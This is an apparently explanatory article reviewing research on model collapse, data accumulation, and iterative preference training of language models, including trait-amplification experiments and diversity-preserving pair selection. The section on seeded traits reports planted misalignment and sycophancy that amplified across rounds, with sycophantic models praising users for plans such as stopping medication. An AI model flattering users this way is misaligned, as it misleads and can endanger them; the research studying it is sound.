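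Later generations of OPT-125m wrote more text that the first model would have given a very high probability. They also made more errors and wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the architects of English church towers, the ninth generation ended up listing black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalizing repetition didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity compared with the original.

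Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity rises at first, then falls and settles 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the damage lasts but doesn't keep growing.

A bigger difficulty is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the rest. Although no judge scored the text, this search still selected for text the model considered probable. Repeating that selection should produce the observed increase in typical text even without sampling error.

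### Keeping the old data

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's text to everything that came before. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data came from models.) Each trained model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a freshly initialized model then trained on either the new stories alone or the whole pile. These are the losses on held-out original stories, where lower is better:

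| Model and sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, data accumulated | Generation 4, data replaced | Generation 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

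Accumulating data enlarges the training set as well as keeping older text, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control that replaced the data each generation but let the dataset grow at the same rate. The small GPT-2 model still got worse, reaching 2.18 by the fourth generation. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the original stories, and some from having more data.

The rows for the two temperatures show how much hidden selection can add. A temperature of 1.0 is plain sampling. At 0.3, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/0.3$ and rescales, which favors tokens that were already likely. A 60/40 choice becomes 79/21, and if the next model imitates that exactly and the sampler repeats the step, it becomes 99/1. No stories were scored at either temperature, but by the fourth generation the loss had risen by 4.00 at 0.3, compared with 0.58 under plain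 sampling.

Plain sampling doesn't reduce diversity by every measure, either. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2 on its own samples at temperature 1.0 for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first. But its most common words had become less dominant, and two randomly chosen words were only about half as likely to match, which indicates more diversity. This fits with drift removing rare items first.

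To explain why accumulation works, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed a simple case. A linear model fits some noisy data, generates new data with fresh noise, and then a new linear model fits those. If each round replaces the data, every round adds its noise in full, and after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the pool when the model first trains on it. Its noise then contributes to the squared error with weight $1/i^2$, and the total is

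$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first model's error, however many rounds follow. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With replacement by ever larger synthetic datasets, as in the control, it is 2.9 times and keeps growing, though slowly. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of statistical models.

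Variety survives accumulation in a similar way. For a bell curve that someone refits each round to $n$ new samples of itself, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples a round, it typically halves about every 68 rounds. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove that if all earlier samples stay in the pool, the average variance settles at

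$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

times its starting value. That is 98.4% with 100 samples a round and 84% with only ten. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Replacing the data made all three sizes worse, and accumulating them did not. When the pool grew but each model trained on a fixed-size random subset, the loss landed between the two and usually leveled off.

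New real data help more than old real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that a bell-curve model eventually converges to the true distribution if each round includes a fixed share of new real samples, however small, even if nobody knows which samples are real. The mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each new batch is synthetic, and convergence slows as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

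This work mostly settles the dispute about average error. Discarding the old data causes error to build up, while keeping it generally prevents the error from growing without limit. What happens to rare behaviours is less clear, because they contribute little to an average. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of them even under realistic conditions, but say that its extent and speed are unknown. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues retrained a generator of face images on accumulated data, its error rose only slowly, but glasses and accessories stopped appearing in the generated faces. The model could still draw glasses and hats when reconstructing real photographs.

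A preference loop that trains only on its newest pairs follows the replacement scheme, so one possible remedy for narrowing is to reuse older samples. Another is to have an external verifier, either a person or a better model, check the synthetic data, which *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* argues prevents collapse. Selecting data this way can restore information lost through repeated retraining, provided the verifier has that information.

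### Seven seeded traits

Drift can also make an unusual behaviour more common, as it did for the rare behaviours that survived in the table. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, looked for this effect in modern language models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before.

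They used seven traits. "Bliss" is a mystical, gushing tone, and "lucky" is superstitious optimism. The others are hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment, which in this case meant giving reckless advice. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 questions for the strength of the trait and for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if

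$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15$$

where $s$ is the trait score, $M_{\text{seed}}$ is the model with the planted trait and $M_j$ is the model after round $j$. In words, the trait had to score at least 15 points above its starting level in some round from the fourth onward. One high round is enough, so the definition is generous, except to traits that start above 85 and have no room to rise.

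The first training regime was supervised fine-tuning, in which models learned to imitate chat answers. Each round normally restarted from the initial model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the generated answers. Traits mostly held steady or faded. The lucky trait rose nearly to the maximum score with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made the outcome more stable, and with enough data the bliss trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

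That dependence on sample size looks like drift, since 30 answers are a very noisy sample of a model's behavior. The replications support this reading. Roe and colleagues took settings that had produced amplification and repeated them with new random seeds. The trait amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. The second result makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait at all. For hopelessness, adding two seed examples could move a model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly. Results also varied greatly between traits. With the original seed model, hopelessness amplified again in 20 of 30 standard repeats, and lucky in none of 20.

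In the second regime, the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how generated text enters future training data through the web. Roe and colleagues tested three traits on four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Traits amplified in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In the largest model, misalignment and bliss amplified with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of these cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so they didn't all depend on one configuration.

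Amplified models usually became incoherent. Amplified "lucky" models ended up writing strings of emojis, and amplified "hopeless" models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural safeguard, since people would notice a broken model. Sycophancy weakens that argument, because the amplified sycophantic models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

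### Continued and restarted preference training

Amplification was common in the third regime, DPO. To plant the trait, Roe and colleagues used 100 pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one came from the initial model. In every later round, the newest model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Each round used between 40 and 160 pairs. The continued runs started each round from the previous round's weights, while the restarted runs always started from the initial model.

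| Training | Restarted each round | Continued from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Rare and fragile amplification | Similar, in tests on hopelessness |
| Imitating documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No clear amplification, in tests on one model |
| DPO | Mostly no amplification | Strong for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

Continuing training from old weights isn't enough to amplify a trait, because the continued document runs didn't amplify one. A preference for newer answers isn't enough either, at least at the scale of most of these experiments. The two together amplified a trait even when it was barely measurable at first, with the first continued rounds scoring close to the initial model.

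An idealized calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Let $p_0$ be the initial model and $p_{j-1}$ the newest one. If $p_{j-1}$ writes all the preferred answers and $p_0$ all the rejected ones, then with unlimited data the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta \log \frac{p_j(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log \frac{p_{j-1}(y)}{p_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side replaces the reward. It is high for anything, good or bad, that the newest model writes more often than the initial model did. In the continued runs the reference model is $p_{j-1}$, so a full round of optimization would multiply the log ratio between the newest model and the initial one by $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that had become 1.1 times as likely as under the initial model, relative to the alternatives, would become $1.1^{11}$, or about 2.9, times as likely.

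For restarted runs, where the reference is $p_0$, the multiplier is $1/\beta$, or 10 instead of 11. The formula therefore predicts almost the same growth, but the experiments contradict it, probably because training stopped long before the optimum. Each round in the main runs made one pass over at most 160 pairs. Continued runs add these short steps together, while restarted runs repeat a similar step from the same starting point. The only restarted setup that amplified a trait fits this explanation. It used a large dataset and a learning rate that didn't decay, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

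Roe and colleagues conclude that developers could prevent amplification by limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. The evidence supports this for small runs, but it doesn't show whether the starting weights or the reference model matters more, because restarting changed both at once. It also doesn't show that restarting would still work with much larger datasets, which allow a bigger step in every round.

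### Amplification without diversity collapse

The continued DPO runs also show that a trait can spread without a loss of variety. Roe and colleagues measured each model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in its answers. In the lucky runs, it rose at first as the trait grew stronger, so the models' wording became less predictable even as their attitude became more uniform. In the three most aggressive runs, the branching factor then fell sharply after the second or third round, and so did coherence.

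Someone monitoring only token-level uncertainty would have seen nothing alarming in the early rounds, and perhaps a slight improvement. But the branching factor, like entropy, doesn't distinguish variety in wording from variety in ideas, so the models may have lost semantic diversity while it rose. In the DPO runs that Roe and colleagues examined closely, sentences also became much shorter by the fourth round, although coherence scores dropped only a little.

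No judge scored the quality of answers in these DPO runs. The newer model's answer won every comparison, even when it was less coherent than the rejected one. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who come to prefer whatever the latest model does. The runs show that a preference can amplify a trait without anyone scoring the answers, but they don't show how a judge would affect that trait. A judge that penalized incoherence would probably have stopped the most extreme runs. It might do little against sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues consider a natural candidate for amplification because users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

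## Repeated preference training on mathematics problems

In the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues, the newest model's answer won every comparison, however bad it was. Preference loops normally have a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. Yuan and colleagues made the model its own judge, and later work on self-judged training builds on their design. Yuan and colleagues measured how good the model's answers were and how well it graded them, but not how varied the answers were. Mathematics problems are convenient for studying variety because an answer key separates right answers from wrong ones, so researchers can check whether each group has become less varied.

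### A model that judges its own answers

Yuan and colleagues began with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This supervised step counts as the first of the paper's three iterations, so only two rounds of DPO followed. In each round, a fixed helper model wrote new prompts and the current model wrote four answers to every prompt. The current model then graded each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the answer's score was the average. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair unless their scores tied, which gave 3,964 pairs in the first DPO round and 6,942 in the second.

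| Measure | Supervised model | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from longer answers. Later versions also won more often when the researchers compared answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. The small loss in mathematics probably occurred because the prompts contained little mathematics.

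The model got better at judging answers as it got better at writing them, even though the new training data contained no grading examples. But greedy selection depends on the model's highest scores, and these were much less reliable than its average comparison. When the final model gave an answer a perfect 5, human raters had ranked that answer first only 43% of the time, compared with roughly a third expected by chance with about three answers per prompt.

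### Accuracy and variety in three loops

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, used an answer key as the judge. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Two contain mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH (high-school competition problems). The others are CommonsenseQA (five-option multiple-choice questions) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks).

In the first round, each model learned from the dataset's solutions. After that, it wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and each answer was marked right or wrong using the answer key. Wu and colleagues compared three training loops that used these marked answers. The supervised loop trained the next model to imitate the correct answers, the DPO loop trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the third loop alternated between the two methods. Every round continued from the previous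 round's weights, as in the runs where Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

Accuracy generally rose, then leveled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Llama 2 7B gained 12.3 points on GSM8K from the supervised loop and peaked at 53.9%. Mistral 7B gained 11.0 points on GSM8K from the alternating loop, but on CommonsenseQA it did best with DPO, gaining 6.5 points. The two loops that used DPO worked best when more than half of the first model's sampled answers were correct, and the supervised loop worked best otherwise. Wu and colleagues consider this rule preliminary.

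Wu and colleagues then measured variety in Mistral 7B, again with 50 answers per problem. They used distinct n-grams of one to five words, semantic diversity and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations in each set of solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds in all three loops, among both correct and incorrect answers. The DPO loop kept slightly more semantic diversity than the supervised one. The alternating loop produced the same trade-off in Llama 2 70B, so the effect is not limited to small models. They report the declines as curves, which makes their size hard to compare with other experiments.

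Sorting the answers by correctness matters because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. A model that becomes more accurate will look less varied overall, even if its correct solutions differ from each other as much as before. But sorting also biases the phrase and equation scores, because larger sets of answers repeat more phrases and equations. If a problem has 10 correct answers in an early round and 40 in a later one, those scores will fall for correct answers even if the model's methods haven't changed. Incorrect answers become fewer in later rounds, which should raise their scores. Those scores fell anyway, so the incorrect answers are the more convincing evidence of narrowing. Semantic diversity mostly avoids this bias because it is averaged over pairs of answers.

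The narrowing among correct answers is harder to explain. An answer key gives them all the same score, and in the idealized formulas, outputs with equal scores keep their starting proportions. The cause must be something the formulas leave out. One candidate is the sampling. Wu and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.75 and excluded the least likely tokens, which made up roughly the last 5% of the probability. If a model imitates such samples exactly, a 60/40 choice between two methods becomes 63/37 after one round and 78/22 after four, even without a judge. Another candidate is drift, because a set of 50 answers will often miss a rare solution method.

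### What the first model could already solve

Wu and colleagues conclude that the loop raises accuracy mainly by teaching a model to select correct answers it could already write, and adds hardly any new ability. They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first model didn't, when both always chose the most probable next token. When they let the first model try each of these problems up to 64 times at a temperature of 0.75, it solved nearly all of them.

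The test shows almost nothing for CommonsenseQA, because random guessing among five options finds the right one within eight tries 83% of the time, and within 64 tries almost always. The result means more for mathematics, where the final answer is usually a number that is hard to guess, although in 64 attempts a model may still reach the right number by wrong reasoning. A model that answers a question correctly once in 64 tries is of little use to someone who asks once, so selection that makes the correct answer the usual one is a real improvement.

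The test also shows only that the first model could solve most of what the later model solved, not whether the later model can still solve everything the first one could. Comparing pass@k before and after training would show that, and researchers have made this comparison for reinforcement learning. The finding is also a concern for oversight, because a bad behaviour that seems to appear during training may have been present from the start, at a rate too low for a few samples to reveal.

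### The gap between easy and hard problems

Wu and colleagues also took the Mistral models they had trained on GSM8K and tested them on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds in the supervised and alternating loops. It rose in the DPO loop, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened in all three. They measured the gap as

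$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

and concluded that DPO had improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The second half of that claim needs more than this ratio. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on level 1 and from 10% to 11% on level 5. The gap widens from 80% to 82%, although the model has improved on both. The ratio does show that the benefit went disproportionately to easy problems.

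Repeated training on a model's own correct answers can favour easy problems, because the model solves them more often. If it solves one problem in 45 of 50 attempts and another in 2, the first can supply over twenty times as many correct examples. A problem that it never solves supplies none. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may also hold back performance on unfamiliar problems, but their experiments don't separate this effect from that of favouring easy problems. Llama 2 70B was an exception, as its accuracy on MATH improved somewhat while it trained on GSM8K.

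### Results on newer models

These experiments date from 2024, and their models are now several generations old. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy in two supervised loops, run for five rounds on medical exam questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Accuracy may have fallen because the model overfitted to easy examples. A variant that collected more of the difficult examples kept improving, though by less each round.

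*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports slowing gains on GSM8K for two Qwen3 models. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 43.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison of tasks by difficulty, accuracy tended to fall on tasks that were too easy from the start and became unstable on those that were too hard.

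Gains can be far larger than in 2024. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B's accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 21% to 66% in 30 training steps. By step 50, its accuracy had slipped to 65% and its answers had grown from about 3,500 tokens to 20,000. That loop uses distillation, in which a model learns from another model's token probabilities, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly preference training works.

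These results all concern accuracy, so they support only half of Wu and colleagues' finding. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) offers a related measurement of variety in a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the model's answers to competition problems were duplicates, compared with 58% when the model without that training was sampled at a low temperature. Some of that increase may come from reaching the same correct result more often.

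### When preferred and rejected answers grow alike

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so as its outputs become more similar, the preferred and rejected answers do too.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the self-judged loop on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds of DPO, using general instructions instead of mathematics. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the pairs from every round to keep the standard constant. The difference in score between preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became steadily more similar.

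The DPO gradient suggests why this could stall training. For one pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log ratios. The last bracket gives the direction of the update. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. If that distance shrinks to zero and the constant doesn't grow, the update vanishes. In plain terms, training can't raise one answer and lower another if they are nearly the same answer.

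To test this diagnosis, they let the initial model write candidates for the rejected answer too, and used its worst answer whenever that scored below the current model's worst. These are the win rates against a GPT-4 model:

| Source of rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Current or initial model | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

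In the first round the current model is the initial model, and the two versions perform almost equally. The advantage appears once the models differ, as expected from the diagnosis. The standard loop kept improving through all four rounds (top row), so the signal weakened but didn't disappear. A smaller score difference isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the difference also shrinks when a model's worst answers get better.

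The full method adds a temporary model, trained one step ahead, that supplies better preferred answers. It reached 29.4% in two rounds, each of which requires two training runs. On Llama 3.1 70B it only slightly outperformed the standard loop, 33.7% to 32.9%, so weak contrast may matter less in larger models. The remedy also resembles the continued DPO runs in which Roe and colleagues saw traits amplify, because both pair newer answers against the initial model's. Here a judge chooses the answers, but any quirk that the judge doesn't penalize and that has become more common since the start will still tend to appear more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Methods that choose pairs for variety within one model's answers avoid this risk.

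In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between the two answers in each preference pair, using a sentence-embedding scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.86 when Mistral 7B wrote both answers and 0.64 in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many different models. These figures show that self-generated pairs are already similar before any repetition, but they don't measure how similarity changes over successive rounds.

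The close, self-generated pairs were still better training data. After a single round of DPO with the same judge, they produced a win rate of 25.2%, compared with 16.4% for pairs from the dataset. Part of this gap again came from longer answers, which grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. After correcting for length, the win rates were 23.7% and 20.8%. With on-policy data, the model learns about answers it actually writes, and this benefit outweighed the weaker contrast between the answers in each pair.

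Shen and colleagues suspect that similar pairs make the gradient too large, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. The two explanations can be reconciled, though neither paper establishes its own by measuring gradients. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ starts at 0.5 when the reference model is a copy of the current one, and it falls only as training separates the pair. Two similar answers are hard to separate, so the factor stays near 0.5 for longer, even though each update is small. Training then keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the answers, and if that is mostly length, answers get longer.

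Similar answers are also harder to rank correctly, and ranking errors give DPO the stopping point that it lacks with a consistent judge. According to Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, if the judge gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons backwards, the gap in log-probability stops growing at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

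beyond where the reference model put it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 5% errors, training could raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of about six trillion. With 40% errors, the factor is 58. A confused judge therefore slows the loop's narrowing, but it also slows its learning.

Shen and colleagues' remedy changes the loss so that the model must separate the two answers in a pair by a wider margin when the reference model already agrees with the judge, and adds a term that rewards imitating the preferred answer. The method scored well on quality and kept answers shorter than several alternatives did. But without the imitation term, the optimum of the changed loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The exponent above 1 acts like a lower temperature. If developers replaced the reference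 model with the newly trained model each round, the range of answers would therefore narrow even if the judge scored every answer the same.

### A proof of stable improvement

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a self-rewarding loop improves stably and overcomes a poor starting model. Their result seems to contradict research that reports collapse mostly because they define success differently.

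In their model of the loop, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The model likes an answer exactly as much as it is inclined to write it. Each round's reference is the previous model, and with unlimited data the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

which again amounts to lowering the temperature. (The paper's objective and loss use $\beta$ in opposite ways, and this formula follows the loss.) Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% and a third one 25%. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After three rounds the wrong answer has 73%, and after five it has 98.6%.

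By the paper's measure, this is a success. Fu and colleagues judge a model by how much probability it gives to its own most likely answer, $y^*$. They define a condition number $\kappa$, the average over prompts of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$, which falls from 2.5 to 1.01 in the example. Their main theorem covers training with $n$ samples per round. With high probability, after $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

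$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ is the initial condition number, $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term in the bracket contains the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A model that starts out undecided therefore ends up almost as decided as one that started out confident.

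The theorem differs from the collapse results in several of its assumptions. It requires that the network can represent the ideal model of each round, which removes one of the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified. It requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to stay above zero in every round, so the top answer must always be distinct and reasonably likely. It also requires a small $\beta$, which makes each step large. Sampling error remains, but it matters only if it changes the model's confidence in its top answer. The theorem does not count the loss of every other answer as an error, whereas Shumailov and colleagues compare each model with real text and count such losses as damage.

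The confidence assumption is hard to satisfy for long answers. If a model gives each token of its most likely 200-token solution a probability of 95%, the whole solution has a probability of about one in 28,500. The bound is then uninformative unless each round has more than 28,500 samples, and the factors $\gamma$ and $\delta$ raise this number further.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds train the model to agree with itself, not with any outside preference. They also call this self-correction a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The proof doesn't support that claim, because it applies equally well when the model's favourite answer is wrong. The proof also doesn't explain the gains on Llama 2 70B. That model graded answers against written criteria after training on examples that agreed with human rankings, so its scores contained information about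 quality that its log-probabilities alone might not.

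## Choosing preference pairs to keep variety

Greedy selection is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to four answers per prompt. Several groups have tried to slow the decline in diversity by choosing pairs differently, most without changing the DPO loss.

### Bringing back older answers

Meta ran into this problem while training its Llama 2 chat models. In each round, the newest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and Meta trained the next version to imitate it. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the version immediately before. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds, and says this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably.

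Meta published no figures for this loss. Its developers noticed it by reading outputs, so they would have missed a lost ability that nobody thought to check. They also found that after preference training they needed a sampling temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 to get the best answers out of 10 to 100 samples, and had to readjust it as training went on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round but sometimes from whichever model was best at a particular skill.

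### Selecting answers that differ from each other

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, combined older answers with a rule for picking varied ones. Their method needs an answer key, and each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes 10 or 50 answers to every training problem.
2. These join the answers from all earlier rounds, and the answer key sorts the pool into correct and incorrect.
3. A filter compares the answers' embeddings and removes extreme outliers, meaning answers unlike nearly all the others.
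4. A program picks one remaining answer at random, then keeps adding whichever answer makes the chosen set most diverse. It does this for correct and incorrect answers, and builds up to five pairs per problem.

The filter is there because selecting for variety alone hurt accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that the most unusual answers were often poor ones.

They trained Mistral 7B for up to six rounds on GSM8K and MATH, the two sets of mathematics problems that Wu and colleagues used. These are the GSM8K results, with both variety scores measured on correct answers:

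| Training data | Distinct n-grams, 10 samples | Distinct n-grams, 50 samples | Semantic diversity, 50 samples | Accuracy, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 0.345 | 0.309 | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Pooling only | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.118 | 0.716 |
| Diverse selection only | 0.388 | 0.440 | 0.145 | 0.716 |
| Both | 0.397 | 0.448 | 0.152 | 0.722 |

At 50 samples, the full method raised the distinct n-gram score by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and most of the gain came from the selection step. Each row of the table shows a method's best round out of six, so the rows may compare different stages of training, which matters when variety falls from round to round. However, the curves for all six rounds show the same advantage, and it grows over time. The selection step maximizes the measures in the table, but the trained models also did better on measures not used for selection, including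 the number of different equation sequences in their solutions.

The extra variety did not reliably help the models solve more problems. On GSM8K, every version solved about 97% of problems within 50 tries, which leaves little room for improvement. On MATH, a better test, the full method raised the share solved within 50 tries from 58.0% to 61.0% when training used 10 samples per problem, but lowered it from 60.6% to 58.6% when training used 50 samples. The gain in distinct n-grams was larger with 50 samples, so much of the new variety may be different write-ups of solutions the model could already find.

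### Why a larger pool can make narrowing worse

Under ordinary selection, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 lowered the distinct n-gram score from 0.345 to 0.309, even though a larger pool contains more different answers. The model trains only on the selected pairs, and in preliminary experiments Qin and colleagues found that the variety of those pairs matters more than the variety of the pool.

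A larger pool also changes which problems supply the pairs. Suppose the model solves an easy problem 90% of the time. Each pair needs a wrong answer, and ten samples contain one on average, so the problem supplies about one pair. With 50 samples it supplies about four, even with the limit of five, so the model gets about four times as much training on a problem it has nearly mastered. Variety also fell most on easy problems. Correct answers became 44% less varied over the rounds on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. The extra training on easy problems probably explains part of the effect, although Qin and colleagues did not test this.

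With a reward model and greedy selection, the effect would be more direct. An answer that scores better than 90% of the model's output has a 39% chance of being selected over nine other randomly sampled answers, but only a 0.6% chance of being selected over 49.

Keeping old samples also preserves more variety than replacing them with new ones. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of growing the pool from 10 answers per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth, both with diverse selection. Keeping the old answers took 60 samples per problem in total, while drawing a whole new pool each round took 210 and left the model less varied. Old samples can include solution methods that the current model rarely produces. Suppose a method's share of answers falls from 5% in the first round to 0.1% by the sixth. The first 10 samples have a 40% chance of including it, but 60 new samples from the sixth-round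 model have only a 6% chance. Keeping old data limits model collapse for a similar reason.

Pooling alone was less reliable. It raised variety on GSM8K, but on MATH with 10 samples it slightly lowered the distinct n-gram score, from 0.647 to 0.636. If pairs are selected without regard to variety, the unusual old answers in the pool can be left out.

### Preferring unusual answers that are good enough

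In Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, Lanchantin and colleagues look for variety only among answers with similar scores. A setting $\rho$ defines two bands. If the scores for a prompt run from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, the upper band contains every answer that scores at least

$$r_{\max} - \rho\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

and the lower band contains every answer within the same distance of the minimum. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the upper band, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the lower band. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss. At $\rho = 0$ the rule is the same as greedy selection, and at $\rho = 50\%$ the two bands cover all the answers.

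Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to measure how unusual a response is: its probability under the model, how rare its words are, and the judgment of a larger language model.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The original model named more than 10% of these people Astrid. The table gives the number of different values as a percentage of valid outputs, from 10,000 attempts per model. Both trained models wrote new answers at every training step.

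| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, using rare words | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 99.8% |

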